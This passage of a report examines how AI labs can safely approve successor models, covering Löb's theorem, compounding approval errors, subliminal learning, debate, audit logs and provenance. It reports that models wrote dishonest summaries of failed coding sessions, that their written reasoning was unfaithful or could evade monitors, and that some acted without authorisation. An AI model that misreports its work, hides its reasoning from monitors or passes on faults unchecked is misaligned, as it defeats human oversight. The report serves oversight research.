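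A company can check that B never merges code before the tests have run, but checking B's judgement about a new training recipe is much harder. MIRI draws a similar contrast between verifying that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement and verifying an AI general that has to run a whole war.

### The Gödel machine

An approver can demand a proof instead of predicting what a system will do. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

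The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which scores how well things are going. A typical utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].

The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, it makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher itself. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching longer and finding something better, so the proof also shows that making the rewrite now gives a higher u than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources.

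The same program proposes and approves changes here, which would break the rules for delegation described earlier. This is tolerable because the machine can build proofs only from fixed axioms and rules of inference, so a persuasive but invalid argument cannot get a change approved. As Schmidhuber acknowledges, the machine must therefore ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Engineers accept changes on weaker evidence all the time, which counts against his further claim that people cannot do much either where no proof exists. A proof also depends on its axioms, so if the utility function omits something that people care about, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is optimal.

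### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor that works the same way. "Tiling" means that a design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. The obstacle they found comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

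Let T be a consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system T can establish "if T can prove φ, then φ is true" only when T can already prove φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with the added assumption that φ is false. T′ proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction, so T′ is consistent. T′ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

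So T cannot prove □φ → φ for every statement φ. If it could, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

Suppose agent A accepts an action only if T proves it is safe. Its proposed successor, B, follows the same rule with the same T but finds proofs faster.

1. A wants to show that every action B takes will be safe.
2. A cannot check these actions one by one, because it cannot predict them.
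3. A does know B's rule: if B takes an action, T proves that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that the action really is safe, A needs "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that statement only for actions that it can also prove safe directly. Proving it for all possible actions would mean proving that even the dangerous ones are safe.

A therefore cannot approve B, even though B follows A's own rule and nothing may be wrong with either. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) traces the difficulty to delegation. To delegate, an agent has to affirm in advance every judgement the other agent might make, rather than the single judgement needed to permit one action. The same difficulty arises when a machine, such as a Gödel machine, modifies its own source code.

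### Partial remedies

One remedy gives each successor a weaker proof system, so it can prove less than its predecessor, though it may be faster. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. But after ten approvals, the latest successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another agent that uses T₀.

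In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares proposed a method called model polymorphism to ease this problem. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built it into software for checking proofs in higher-order logic, a formal language that mathematicians and engineers use for verification. Their system contains a model of itself, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that certain statements provable in the inner model are true in the outer system. The strong assumption that justifies this step cannot justify the same step again inside the inner model. Model polymorphism lets the system repeat the step several times, which it would need to do to verify a program that replaces both itself and its replacement mechanism.

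*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* also describes a simpler remedy, which is to let the second agent think but not act. The first agent then faces an easier problem that it can handle. A laboratory could apply this by letting a successor propose, test and recommend while an existing approver keeps the authority. The approver could still benefit from the successor's greater ability, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it.

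The formal work has not gone much further. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the results cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as agents that accept any outcome above a threshold. It adds that whoever builds a new agent must also give it the right goals, and trusting the new agent's reasoning does not ensure that it has them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid the problem.

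### How far this applies to trained networks

Löb's theorem does not prevent Claude from approving the next Claude, because a language model has no list of axioms and its approval of a successor is not a theorem. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer human approvers, since people cannot prove that their own reasoning is sound either.

Builders of self-improving systems have mostly given up on proving that a modification is an improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that recent systems, including some named after the Gödel machine, rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores instead. They also prove that, for the programs they define, no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. They find no evidence that current language models have the complete access to their own workings that full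 self-modification would require.

MIRI's researchers studied proofs as the best available model of very careful reasoning, but they never expected real systems to act only on proofs. MIRI told the funder Open Philanthropy that the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. It also argued that many of the same obstacles reappear in early logics that use probabilities, which is some reason to take the obstacles seriously, but the matter is open. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a reasoner that weighs heuristic arguments might trust itself without running into Löb's theorem, though nobody yet has a clear picture of how such a reasoner would work.

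The obstacle does show a flaw in the argument "My successor reasons much as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound." In formal logic, an agent that relies on this argument becomes inconsistent. When a trained model makes the argument, it is only weak evidence, because it assumes the reliability that the company wants to check. A company should therefore give little weight to a model's general endorsement of its successor, and ask for specific findings that somebody else can verify.

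Proof remains useful for the software around a model. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that can change the rules by which they run if each change comes with a proof that a small, trusted checker accepts. A language model can write the proof because nobody has to trust the proof's author. In one example, the checker lets a program treat "(2 3 4)" as multiplication, giving 24, because ordinary sums still have the same results. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A laboratory could require such proofs for the program that enforces an approver's permissions. But nobody knows how to write "this model will not mislead its users" in a form that a proof checker could use.

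A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about tiling agents, suggests avoiding some of the difficulty by assuming that the learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level" above the AI, which can still become very powerful. The earlier rule that an approver cannot change its own instructions, tests or scope serves a similar purpose.

### How errors add up along a chain

An approval is sound if the approved model is safe and fit to judge the next one. If each approval is sound with probability p, independently of the others, then n successive approvals are all sound with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 20, this is about 0.82, so there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one unsafe or unfit model has gained authority. After 69 approvals, the chance that all were sound is about half.

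To be 99% sure that all twenty approvals are sound, a company would need each one to be sound with probability 0.9995. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, the company would need about 6,000 trials without a mistake to support that claim, and no company will train 6,000 successors.

Real approvals are not independent. Correlated errors can make it more likely that a chain contains no mistakes, but they can also mean more wrong approvals when mistakes do occur. If a single blind spot caused all the mistakes, the chance that all twenty approvals were sound could be as high as 99%, but in the remaining 1% of cases every approval could be wrong.

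Errors compound faster if the capability gap between approver and successor grows with each approval. If the error rate is 1% for the first five approvals and then doubles every five, the chance that all twenty are sound falls to 46%. Training can have a similar effect. Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator's blind spots may grow stronger with each round if developers revise it using outputs it selected earlier. Once an unsound model becomes the approver, it may miss its own fault in the next model, so the chain is unlikely to correct itself.

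People can reset the chain by checking models against a fixed standard. For example, they could examine every fifth model and, if it fails, rebuild from the last model that passed. The table is based on the assumptions that faults never disappear by themselves and that the check never rejects a sound model.

| How the chain works | Chance that the twentieth model is sound |
|---|---|
| 1% error rate, no outside check | 82% |
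| Error rate doubles every five approvals, no outside check | 46% |
| 1% error rate, and a check every five models that catches half of the unsound ones | 90% |
| 1% error rate, and a check every five models that catches 90% of the unsound ones | 98% |

The check resets the chain only if it is independent of the models in the chain. People have to compare each model with a fixed baseline and keep the tests up to date. If they read only a summary written by a model in the chain, they may miss the same problems that model missed. The company also has to keep the weights of the last model that passed and a list of everything later models changed, or it will have nothing to go back to.

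*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead describes a system in which every modification has to pass a statistical gate with a fixed error budget. A company could apply the idea to successors by accepting a total risk of 5% and allowing 2.5% for the first approval, 1.25% for the second and so on. The total would never exceed 5%, however long the chain became. But the tenth approval could have an error rate of only about 1 in 20,000, so the company would need ever stronger evidence as the models became harder to judge. The paper's system also keeps its base model frozen and only selects among things the model can already do, whereas a successor has new weights and may do things no earlier model did.

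### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also influence its successor through the training data it writes, even when a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and used these to train a "student", a copy of the original model without the trait. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the trait had no such effect.

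The researchers got similar results with computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning. In another version, the teacher was misaligned, and they also removed numbers with bad connotations. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

The trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. It also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started from the same weights. The student had to be trained on the numbers; seeing them in a prompt had no effect. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation: if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move it away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. In a follow-up, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the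 effect was fragile and that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

These experiments tested simple traits in artificial settings and don't show that laboratories' successors are inheriting faults in this way. But a successor that starts from its predecessor's weights and learns from its predecessor's text would meet the main condition. Starting from new random weights would avoid that condition, though the successor could still learn bad habits that appear openly in the text.

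A company therefore cannot approve such data by reading them, and an AI reviewer may not do better. The company should know which model wrote the data and test the successor for any faults found in that model. Finding the same fault in both would not prove that the data transmitted the fault. Gong and colleagues point out that several descendants may fail in the same way for other reasons, so investigators need to trace where the data came from and test each descendant separately.

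### Helping a weaker judge

AI can help people judge work that they could not have produced. The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model points out possible faults and a person checks them. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they read AI critiques. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

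A critique of a successor can give people something to verify. For example, the finding "This model becomes less honest in long conversations" is useful if it comes with the conversations and a test others can repeat. But a critique does not help with faults the critic misses.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. A false claim should be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws in it. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. With debate, accuracy rose from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker models acting as judges.

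The judges could rely on quotations that software had checked against the story, but a debate about a successor would have no such complete text to settle it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in the same year. Debate again helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but when they were only more capable than the judge, it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Judging a successor whose logs and code are already open to the approver is closer to the case where the debaters are only more capable.

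In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, and researchers test whether it outperforms its supervisor. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, could come close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. Anthropic's agents worked on the same problem in the April 2026 experiment described earlier.

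All these experiments used questions with known answers because they could not have been scored otherwise. A company that trains a successor on a weaker model's labels will not know which of the weaker model's errors the successor has learned. Good average results may also hide the cases that matter most to an approver, such as rare situations in which the successor behaves badly.

The help may not be enough as the gap in capability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They expressed the gap as a difference in Elo rating, the measure used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. At that gap, they estimated the overseer would succeed 52% of the time in debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games.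 They also modelled a chain in which each model oversees the next, and the estimated success rates fell further as the final system grew stronger. Games are a crude stand-in for approving a model, but the results suggest that a company should measure again how much the help benefits its approvers whenever the gap changes, instead of assuming an earlier figure still holds.

### Whether to defer to AI approvers

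If AI approvers become better judges than people, it may seem perverse to let people overrule them. The case for deferring goes roughly like this:

1. An approver can earn trust by making many decisions whose outcomes people later learn.
2. A good enough record shows how well it will judge the next successor.
3. As successors become more capable, people get worse at judging them.
4. When a better judge and a worse one disagree, following the better one gives better results on average.
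5. So once an approver's record is better than people's, its decisions should stand without theirs.

The second premise is the weakest, because the record would come mostly from code changes and from models less capable than the one under review. Even if we grant it, the conclusion does not follow from the fourth premise, because a company can require approval from both the person and the AI instead of choosing one judge. If their misses were independent, even a person who misses half of all unsound successors would catch half of those the AI misses. However much their misses overlap, adding the person's veto cannot let through a successor that the AI would have blocked.

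The person will also block some sound successors, and one of these might have been safer than the model it would have replaced. The people who run the AI approver might also test it less carefully because they count on the human check. Defenders of deference can fairly raise both objections, but a company can reconsider a refusal next month with better evidence. A mistaken approval may go unnoticed, and it puts an unsound model in a position to approve others.

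The case for keeping a human decision at every generation rests on different premises:

1. An unsound successor can pass its faults on and approve later models that share them.
2. An approver from the same line of models may share its successor's faults, so its approval is weak evidence that they are absent.
3. People's judgement does not come from that line.
4. People can still find some faults that AI approvers miss.
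5. A company trains few successors, so it can afford a careful human decision about each one.
6. So a person should decide at every generation.

The 2024 red line would already require explicit human approval for most successors. The best reply is that the third and fourth premises may stop being true. People increasingly judge a model from tests, analyses and summaries produced by AI, so their judgement comes to depend on the same line of models they are judging. Human reviewers may not add much even in easier cases. The paid testers described earlier, for example, caught very few of the dangerous commands that auto mode had missed.

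That reply shows that a human decision can become a formality, but not that the AI's approval is reliable. A company can test how much its own reviewers add by giving them the usual evidence about a model with a planted fault and seeing whether they reject it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise, in which four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

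If the people who approve successors can no longer find faults in a new model, the company has lost the check that stops faults from passing from one model to the next. It would do better to take a smaller step than to let the current model approve its successor alone. It could give the new model a narrower job, let it give advice but not make decisions, or train a less capable successor that people can still assess.

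A company can also defer to an AI approver only in part. It can make the approver's refusals binding until a person has investigated them, long before it is ready to rely on the approver's consent. If a refusal was mistaken, the team whose model is waiting will have a strong reason to point that out.

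## Keeping a record that others can check

When a company finds a fault in its newest model, the cause may be a change that someone approved two models earlier. By then the approver may have left, and the AI reviewer that advised her may no longer be running. The company would still have the audit trail, the record of who proposed, checked and approved the change, on what evidence and with what result. A later reviewer should be able to use it to reconstruct the decision and to argue that it was wrong.

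### What one approval record contains

An entry such as "New data mix, approved by L. Brandt" does not identify the files, so nobody can tell whether the version Brandt approved is the one that ran. It also leaves out what she saw and what she didn't ask for.

The made-up record below describes a change to a training recipe. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

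| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Final stage of training uses 25% model-written text instead of 10%. Recipe version 14 becomes version 15 (fingerprints of both files and of the added text attached) |
| Rating | Consequence 3, reversibility 2, reach 3, novelty 2; rated by the evaluation team |
| Proposer | Research agent running model M5, instructions version 31, on a task set by P. Okafor |
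| Recommender | AI reviewer running model M4, instructions version 12: approve |
| Approvers | L. Brandt (head of training) and S. Iyer (evaluation team) |
| Evidence seen | All six small training runs, including two failed ones that the proposer had left out; 200 of the added texts, drawn at random; the AI reviewer's report, opened after both approvers had noted a first verdict |
| Tests run | Arithmetic up 3.1 points; honesty in long conversations down 0.4, where repeated runs vary by about 1 |
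| Tests omitted | Any run at full scale, because of cost; honesty tests in 22 languages, for lack of graders |
| Reasons | Brandt: arithmetic improved in all four completed runs. Iyer: the drop in honesty may be chance, so test again during training |
| Dissent | H. Sato (data team) wanted to wait, because M4 wrote the added text and also reviewed the change, and nobody has checked whether M4's faults pass to a model trained on it |
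| Conditions | Pause after a fifth of the run and repeat the honesty tests. Approval lapses on 30 April |
| Answerable person | L. Brandt |
| Time | Requested 9 March, decided 14 March |
| Inherited by | Model M6 (from 20 March); code reviewer version 9, built on M6 (from 2 June) |

If M6 later shows one of M4's faults, investigators can learn from Sato's dissent where to look and that the approvers knew of the risk. Proposers will be most tempted to leave the section on omitted tests blank, so the form should list the company's standard tests, and proposers should enter a result or a reason for the omission beside each.

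The record should include the versions of an AI reviewer's model and instructions, because these can change while the reviewer's name stays the same. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on AI agents, also includes in each record the exact versions of the rules applied and the result of every condition.

An approval also has to be tied to the exact change. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a made-up example of a firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires a permission for that specific recipient and attachment, and the server that issues permissions has none, so the firm's claim fails. In a laboratory, the training software should refuse to load any recipe whose fingerprint does not match an approval.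 Otherwise someone could edit the recipe after Brandt had signed. An agent's own statement that it has permission should not count as evidence, since Gong and colleagues cite a benchmark that links agents' false memories of permission to unauthorised actions.

### Making alterations visible

Reviewers also need to know that nobody has rewritten the record since. A hash chain helps by computing each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

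hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the function that computes fingerprints. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the principle. Start from 0, add the number in the entry to the previous fingerprint, multiply by 37 and keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Languages tested: 41 | (0 + 41) × 37 = 1,517 | 517 |
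| 2. Languages that got worse: 6 | (517 + 6) × 37 = 19,351 | 351 |
| 3. People who approved: 2 | (351 + 2) × 37 = 13,061 | 061 |

Suppose somebody later changes the 6 to a 0. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 129 for the second entry instead of the stored 351. If the forger replaces 351 with 129, the third entry comes out as 847 instead of 061. Deleting the second entry would also be detected, because the third then comes out as 203.

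However, a forger who can write to the whole log can replace every later fingerprint and leave a perfectly consistent chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, uses a chain of this kind and acknowledges that only a fingerprint stored elsewhere would expose a complete rewrite. The company should therefore send its latest fingerprint, here 061, to an outside party every day. That party needs only the fingerprint, so it learns no trade secrets. It can show that the log has changed but cannot restore it, which is why somebody outside the team should also hold a full copy. (The toy function has only a thousand possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find a false entry that fits. Nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.)

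A digital signature adds evidence of who made the decision. The approver's software computes it from the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an AI agent can use an engineer's key, her signature shows only that she or some software on her computer signed the record.

Neither the proposer nor the approver should be able to write to the log. A separate service, run by people with no stake in the release date, can receive the proposer's requests and the approver's decisions and record them. The service leaves existing entries unchanged and adds a new one to correct a mistake or to record that another system has inherited the change.

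*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an operator keeps its own log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. They may not get to see the log at all. In a letter published by his office, US Rep. Casar told Anthropic that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance about its safeguards while it withheld the logs.

Old records may contain personal data that the company has to delete. With *aiAuthZ*, an operator can erase the contents of old entries but keep their fingerprints, so others can still verify the chain. However, a fingerprint doesn't contain the information someone would need to contest a decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that protection against tampering is meaningful only if it covers the full account of a decision, not just a summary. A company should keep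 the evidence behind a change for as long as any system that inherited that change is in use.

### Finding what the log leaves out

An unbroken chain shows that nobody has altered the entries, but not that every event was recorded. If an engineer starts a training run and nothing logs it, the chain is still unbroken.

The remedy is a second record kept by a different person or system. *Hearsay* (2026) describes one for AI agents, in which a process outside the agent's software logs every request to the model and every reply. Checking each record against the other reveals events that are missing, made up or altered in the agent's own record. A laboratory could compare its approvals with the training cluster's own list of the recipes it has loaded. Any run without an approval has bypassed the gate. If an approved recipe has no matching run, that may be harmless, or the cluster's list may be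 incomplete.

Zhao sets out what such a comparison can establish. Suppose a company claims that two people approved every recipe it used in October. If the approval log for October is complete, one run with an unapproved recipe contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the company needs a valid approval for each run and evidence that the cluster recorded every run. If it has lost a week of approvals and nothing else contradicts the claim, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should say which record is missing. The company has to settle the policy, the period, the records and who writes them before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, it can adjust the claim to fit the results.

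### Tying a model to its code and data

The approval names a training recipe, but the company deploys a set of weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them which recipe produced them. Software engineers have a similar problem with finished programs and have developed provenance standards for it.

Under in-toto, an open standard, each production step generates a signed statement that lists the fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. The project's owner also signs a plan that lists the required steps and who may carry them out. For a model, the steps might be collecting data, filtering, training and testing. Software then checks that the output of each step is the input of the next. If somebody alters the dataset between filtering and training, the fingerprints will not match.

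SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far others can rely on statements of origin. Its first build level requires that a statement exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the code it is building. Applied to a training run, the third level would stop a research agent whose code runs inside the job from forging the record of what the job used. SLSA's levels are designed for software builds, so a laboratory has to decide what counts as an input to training.

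Model signing covers the finished model. A tool computes a fingerprint for each of the model's files and signs the list, so anyone who loads the model can check that its weights are the ones the company approved. The signature does not show that the model is safe, or how the company trained it, unless the earlier statements are attached.

A record can also name the wrong reviewer. The record above names M4, but the software that wrote "M4" might have been calling another model. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety commitments, describes a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic (the pieces of text that models receive and produce), which exposed one rare and harmless glitch.

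### Rebuilding as a check

All these statements depend on the machines that sign them. For ordinary software, a stronger check is for someone else to build the program from the same source code and compare the results bit by bit.

Independent rebuilding can even expose corruption in a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, pointed out in 1984 that a compiler could carry a fault that appears nowhere in its source code and pass it on to every new version of itself. David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source doesn't account for, the final result should be identical to it.

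A similar test would be very useful for a model that may pass faults to its successor, but large training runs can rarely be repeated exactly. Thousands of chips add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and because of rounding, the order affects the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Over a long run, such differences can grow until a repeat of the run produces clearly different weights.

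Engineers can force operations to run in a fixed order, which slows the run somewhat, but a full repeat would still take about as much computing as the original. A check that needs less computing is to rerun a short stretch from a saved intermediate version and see whether the result falls within the usual variation between runs. This might reveal that the team used the wrong data in that stretch, but it would miss any change whose effect is smaller than that variation.

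### Tracing what inherited a bad change

The linked statements form a lineage record, which shows what each dataset, model and tool came from. Suppose Sato was right and the text M4 wrote has damaged M6. The company can search forward from recipe version 15 to find M6, the code reviewer built on M6, and any text M6 has written for M7. It then knows what to withdraw, although withdrawing a system already in use is a separate problem.

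The search should cover changes that affected systems approved, as well as anything derived from the ingredient in question. If the reviewer built on M6 has approved 4,000 changes, all of them need another review, even if none contains anything derived from recipe 15.

Lineage shows only that M7 could have inherited the fault, so the company still has to test M7. The record also misses routes that nobody logged, such as an engineer copying one of M6's ideas by hand.

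Lineage records also become less useful with age. Once several models in a row have written data and code for the next, nearly everything the company runs will descend from nearly every early change. Withdrawing everything derived from one early change would mean withdrawing almost everything. This is a reason to test each new model for its predecessors' known faults while it still has few descendants.

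### Too much to read

Anthropic's engineers write that their merges per day grew more than tenfold, and that source control, the system that stores and combines code changes, became their biggest development bottleneck. If a company makes 500 changes a day and each adds 2,000 words to the log, the log grows by a million words a day. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read one day's entries.

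Fixed fields let software do most of the searching. It can list the changes that people approved in under two minutes, those with omitted tests, and those that the same model proposed and reviewed. People then read these and a random sample of the rest. In *Hearsay*'s tests, readers who also had the outside log gave no better answers, so more material does not necessarily help a reader. *Hearsay* therefore uses fixed rules for its comparison instead of a reader's judgement.

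Having an AI system summarise the log is a shortcut, but the summary may be dishonest. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, gives test figures from Anthropic's system card (the safety document published with a model). The models had to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, while three newer models did so between 3.7% and 6.0% of the time. One of these, Mythos 5, was more likely to call a real bug a "design decision" than to flag it.

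This is a great improvement, but if 50 of the day's 500 changes came from sessions like these, an error rate of 4.6% would still produce two or three dishonest summaries a day, each about a change with something wrong. A company can have a different model from the one that did the work write the summary, and require each statement in it to link to a log entry. Somebody should also check some summaries against the full record, particularly for what they leave out.

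### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Even a log of everything an AI approver wrote may not show why it approved a change. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning, or chain of thought, only 25% of the time.

According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that year that called monitoring written reasoning valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating, and in adversarial tests it could sometimes avoid detection. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra scored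 60.9% for control over its written reasoning, up from 16.1% for Sol.

OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol overall to violate security and safety restrictions. An approver built on such a model may well give its real reasons in ordinary use, but a company can't confirm this by reading the reasons it gives. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

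Even when a model records its real reasons for a decision, those reasons can be bad. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* names "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment issues behind incidents in which its models acted without authorisation. A complete log of such reasoning would show how the model reached its conclusion, but would not justify the conclusion.

Written reasons are most useful as leads. The company should investigate if an approver writes that it skipped a test, and needs other evidence if the approver writes that it checked everything. The company can also test a stated reason by experiment. Suppose M4 wrote that it recommended the new recipe because arithmetic had improved in all four completed runs. Engineers can give the same version of M4 the same file with the improvement removed from two of the runs. If M4 still recommends approval every time,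 improvement in all four runs did not decide its recommendation. Engineers can run this experiment only if the record includes the exact model, instructions and inputs.

Nobody can rerun a human approver's decision in this way. As Zhao notes, the logs cannot show what the approver understood when she approved. In a comprehension audit, auditors can at least ask her what she understood.

### What an internal record cannot settle

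Even an honest and complete record may lack the information needed to judge a decision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, make this argument about whether a system still pursues the goal that people authorised:

1. Two runs can leave exactly the same internal record, although the system has kept to its goal in one and drifted from it in the other.
2. A monitor that reads only the record receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same verdict.
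3. One of those verdicts is wrong.
4. Adding more monitors does not help if they read the same record.
5. Only information from outside the record can separate the two cases.

Their example is a reference in a scientific paper. A false reference can look just like a real one, so a checker has to search the literature to find out whether the cited work exists. In the same way, a record saying that the web-page filter removed only near-identical pages would read the same whether those pages were advertisements or most of the text in a small language.

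The conclusion rules out only a monitor that is right in every possible case, so one that is right in most cases may still be worth having. A company can also add outside information to the record, such as a count of the removed pages in each language. The missing information need not come from a person. Li and colleagues accept that reliable labels or an authorised specification can supply it, and that machines can do the routine checks. They consider human judgement indispensable for setting and revising a system's goals, but this follows from their assumption that the system serves human purposes, not from the argument about records.

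They also offer a rule for how often to bring in outside information. Suppose each step is right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, and the whole stretch of steps between checks should be right with probability at least τ. The longest such stretch is ln τ ÷ ln p steps, rounded down, which is 10 steps for p = 0.99 and τ = 0.9. However, p is hard to know, and a company has to estimate it from cases with known outcomes.

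### What the law requires and what Anthropic has promised

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist. Zhao explains that this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Providers and users of these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise.

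These duties would help little with the approvals discussed here. An AI system that reviews a laboratory's training code is not among the uses in Annex III, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. The article also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. Six months is also a short time to keep records of a change whose effects may appear only in the next model.

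Anthropic has set itself a goal closer to what is needed, which its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls an "eyes on everything" state. By 1 January 2027, the company wants to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The goal was still open when Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October 2026, and the target date was the same as in May.

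If Claude searches the records, it will often be reading about work by other copies of Claude, and may overlook what they overlooked. Anthropic could plant known problems in the records and count how many Claude finds. Planted problems would also have helped with an earlier check, in which Anthropic examined a sample of its later-stage training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic no longer runs this check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent rerun also found nothing, which may mean that the data were clean or that the check could not detect the problems in them.

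The roadmap doesn't promise to open these records to outsiders, but Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on what access such evaluators need and how governments can support them.

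## Securing time to decide and the power to refuse

A good record helps people trace a mistaken approval, but to prevent one, they have to decide before the change takes effect. For a successor model, they have to finish the review before that model starts work on the next one. Finishing in time gets harder as development speeds up.

### When models arrive faster than reviews

Suppose one team reviews every new model, and a thorough review takes 60 days. The second model is ready 100 days after the first. Each later interval is 20% shorter than the one before, because the models speed up the work. The table counts days from the completion of the first model.

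| Model | Finished | Review starts | Verdict | Next model finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 180 |
| 3 | 180 | 180 | 240 | 244 |
| 4 | 244 | 244 | 304 | 295 |
| 5 | 295 | 304 | 364 | 336 |
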